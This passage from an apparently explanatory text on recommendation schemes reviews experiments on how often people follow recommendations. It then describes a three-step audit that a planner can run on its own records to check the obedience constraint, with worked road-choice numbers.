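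When some agents disobey, others can have reason to disobey too, as the market with two sellers shows. Under the organizer's draw, a seller told to go to B expects the other to be in A with probability 3/4, which is just enough for her to obey. If the other seller follows recommendations only 80 per cent of the time, that probability drops to 0.65. Her expected payoff is then 1.65 in B and 2.05 in A, so she should disobey. Even if the organizer recommends only splits, with no trials, a seller told to go to B should obey only if the other follows at least 75 per cent of the time. In the laboratory, participants followed acceptable advice at rates close to that limit. Schemes with one agent per round are less exposed to this problem, because the planner sees whether earlier agents obeyed before it makes the next recommendation.

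Whether people follow a recommendation also depends on whether it is public or private. *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) compared public and private recommendations with the same expected payoffs in the game of Chicken and found significantly different follow rates. An experiment by Ziegler (2023), described in *For the 'Greater Good'* (Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol, 2024), found that people followed private messages less often than public ones, so the private messages failed to deliver their theoretical advantage. Ziegler attributes this partly to a dislike of complexity and of unequal treatment, which is a problem for any scheme that singles out some agents to explore.

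Dasgupta and colleagues ran a larger test, with 2,600 people online. Groups of four chose between two options, each with room for two people, and a random order decided who got their first choice. Participants knew what one option was worth to them but only the possible values of the other. Some received a private recommendation designed to maximize the group's total payoff, some received full information and some received neither. About 71.5 per cent followed the recommendation. That was too few for recommendations to outperform full information, even when individual and group interests agreed and recommendations should in theory have produced the best possible outcome.

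A route-choice experiment found a higher rate of following, but it is weaker evidence. In *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, Zhu and Savla (2022) had 33 students choose among three routes 100 times each. The recommendations satisfied the obedience constraint, and the screen showed how earlier participants had rated them. Participants followed about 87 per cent of the time. However, the experimenters had told them to follow in proportion to the displayed rating, and paid them for choosing as earlier participants had rather than for short travel times. The slider for new ratings started at the maximum, and most participants left it there in at least half of their rounds.

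None of these experiments tests an exploration scheme. The mediator or computer already knew the payoffs, so no participant took a risk that improved the advice to later ones. The language-model simulations by Arghal and colleagues, described earlier, don't test one either, because their record never included outcomes. A direct test would need people to choose in turn, with an option that nobody had tried, real earnings at stake, and recommendations that depended on what earlier participants had found.

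### An audit the planner can run

A planner can check much of this on its own records. For every round, it should store the recommendation, the action taken, the payoff, and the probability with which the policy made each possible recommendation given the record at that point. The audit then has three steps:

1. Compare how often the planner recommended each action with how often the announced policy should recommend it.
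2. Break down refusals by recommendation, type of agent and place in line.
3. For each recommended action, compare its average payoff with an estimate of what the same agents would have earned from each alternative.

The third step corresponds most closely to the obedience constraint and is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose 1,200 towns, each with its own pair of roads, use the earlier hidden-exploration scheme with blocks of seven. The auditor looks at the eighth driver in each town. The scheme recommends the side road to about 343 of these drivers, 200 because the main road did badly in its first seven trips and 143 as explorers. These 343 drivers get 0.5 on average from the side road and would have got the same from the main road, so the constraint just holds.

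An auditor who estimated the main road's payoff from those first seven trips would get 0.43 and wrongly conclude that the advice was well worth following. The planner recommended the side road in the 200 towns with bad news because the early results were poor, but some of those results were bad luck, so the estimate is too low. The auditor needs fresh trips on the main road in these towns, but the planner is sending everyone down the side road.

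The planner can create this evidence by randomly sending one driver in ten down the main road when the news is bad. This slightly weakens the recommendation to take the side road, so blocks have to grow from seven drivers to eight. The auditor then weights each main-road trip by the probability of a side-road recommendation in that round, divided by the probability of a main-road one. A trip in a town with bad news counts 0.9/0.1 = 9 times, and a trip in a town with good news counts (1/8)/(7/8) = 1/7 times. The weighted average estimates the payoff that drivers told to take the side road would have received on the main road.

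Broken promises show up sooner in the first step. If the planner with blocks of seven secretly explored twice per block, it would send 40 per cent of eighth drivers down the side road instead of 29. With 1,200 towns, chance typically moves this share by only 1.3 percentage points, so the excess would be unmistakable. But the resulting payoff gap of 0.07 would be only about twice its standard error, even with as many fresh trips on the main road as on the side road.

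The obedience constraint averages over all the road qualities that might have been true, but a planner with a single town has data from only one of them. If the side road is bad, each driver sent there loses on average, even under a perfectly incentive-compatible policy. The planner can still estimate swap regret from a single long record, and this is the right quantity for agents who are unsure of their place in line. But the planner can learn little from it about the second agent, whose loss barely changes an average over a million rounds.

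The data also don't show the payoff of an action that nobody has tried. In a game, the value of disobeying depends on what everyone else did, so the auditor needs the payoffs of joint actions that may never have occurred. Duffy and Feltovich could calculate what each subject would have earned from the other action because they had set every payoff themselves. Switching would have lowered subjects' payoffs by an average of 0.47 points per round with the good advice and raised them by 0.06 with the "very good" advice.

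Agents who refuse a recommendation may also differ from those who follow it. If they do, their payoffs from the alternative are a poor estimate of what the followers would have earned from it. The comparison should therefore include everyone who received a recommendation and rely on the planner's own random draws.

A high follow rate also does not show that agents have judged the advice correctly. In the experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues, 38 per cent of participants followed recommendations that went against their own interests. Mistakes on a comprehension quiz indicated that most of these participants had misunderstood the game.
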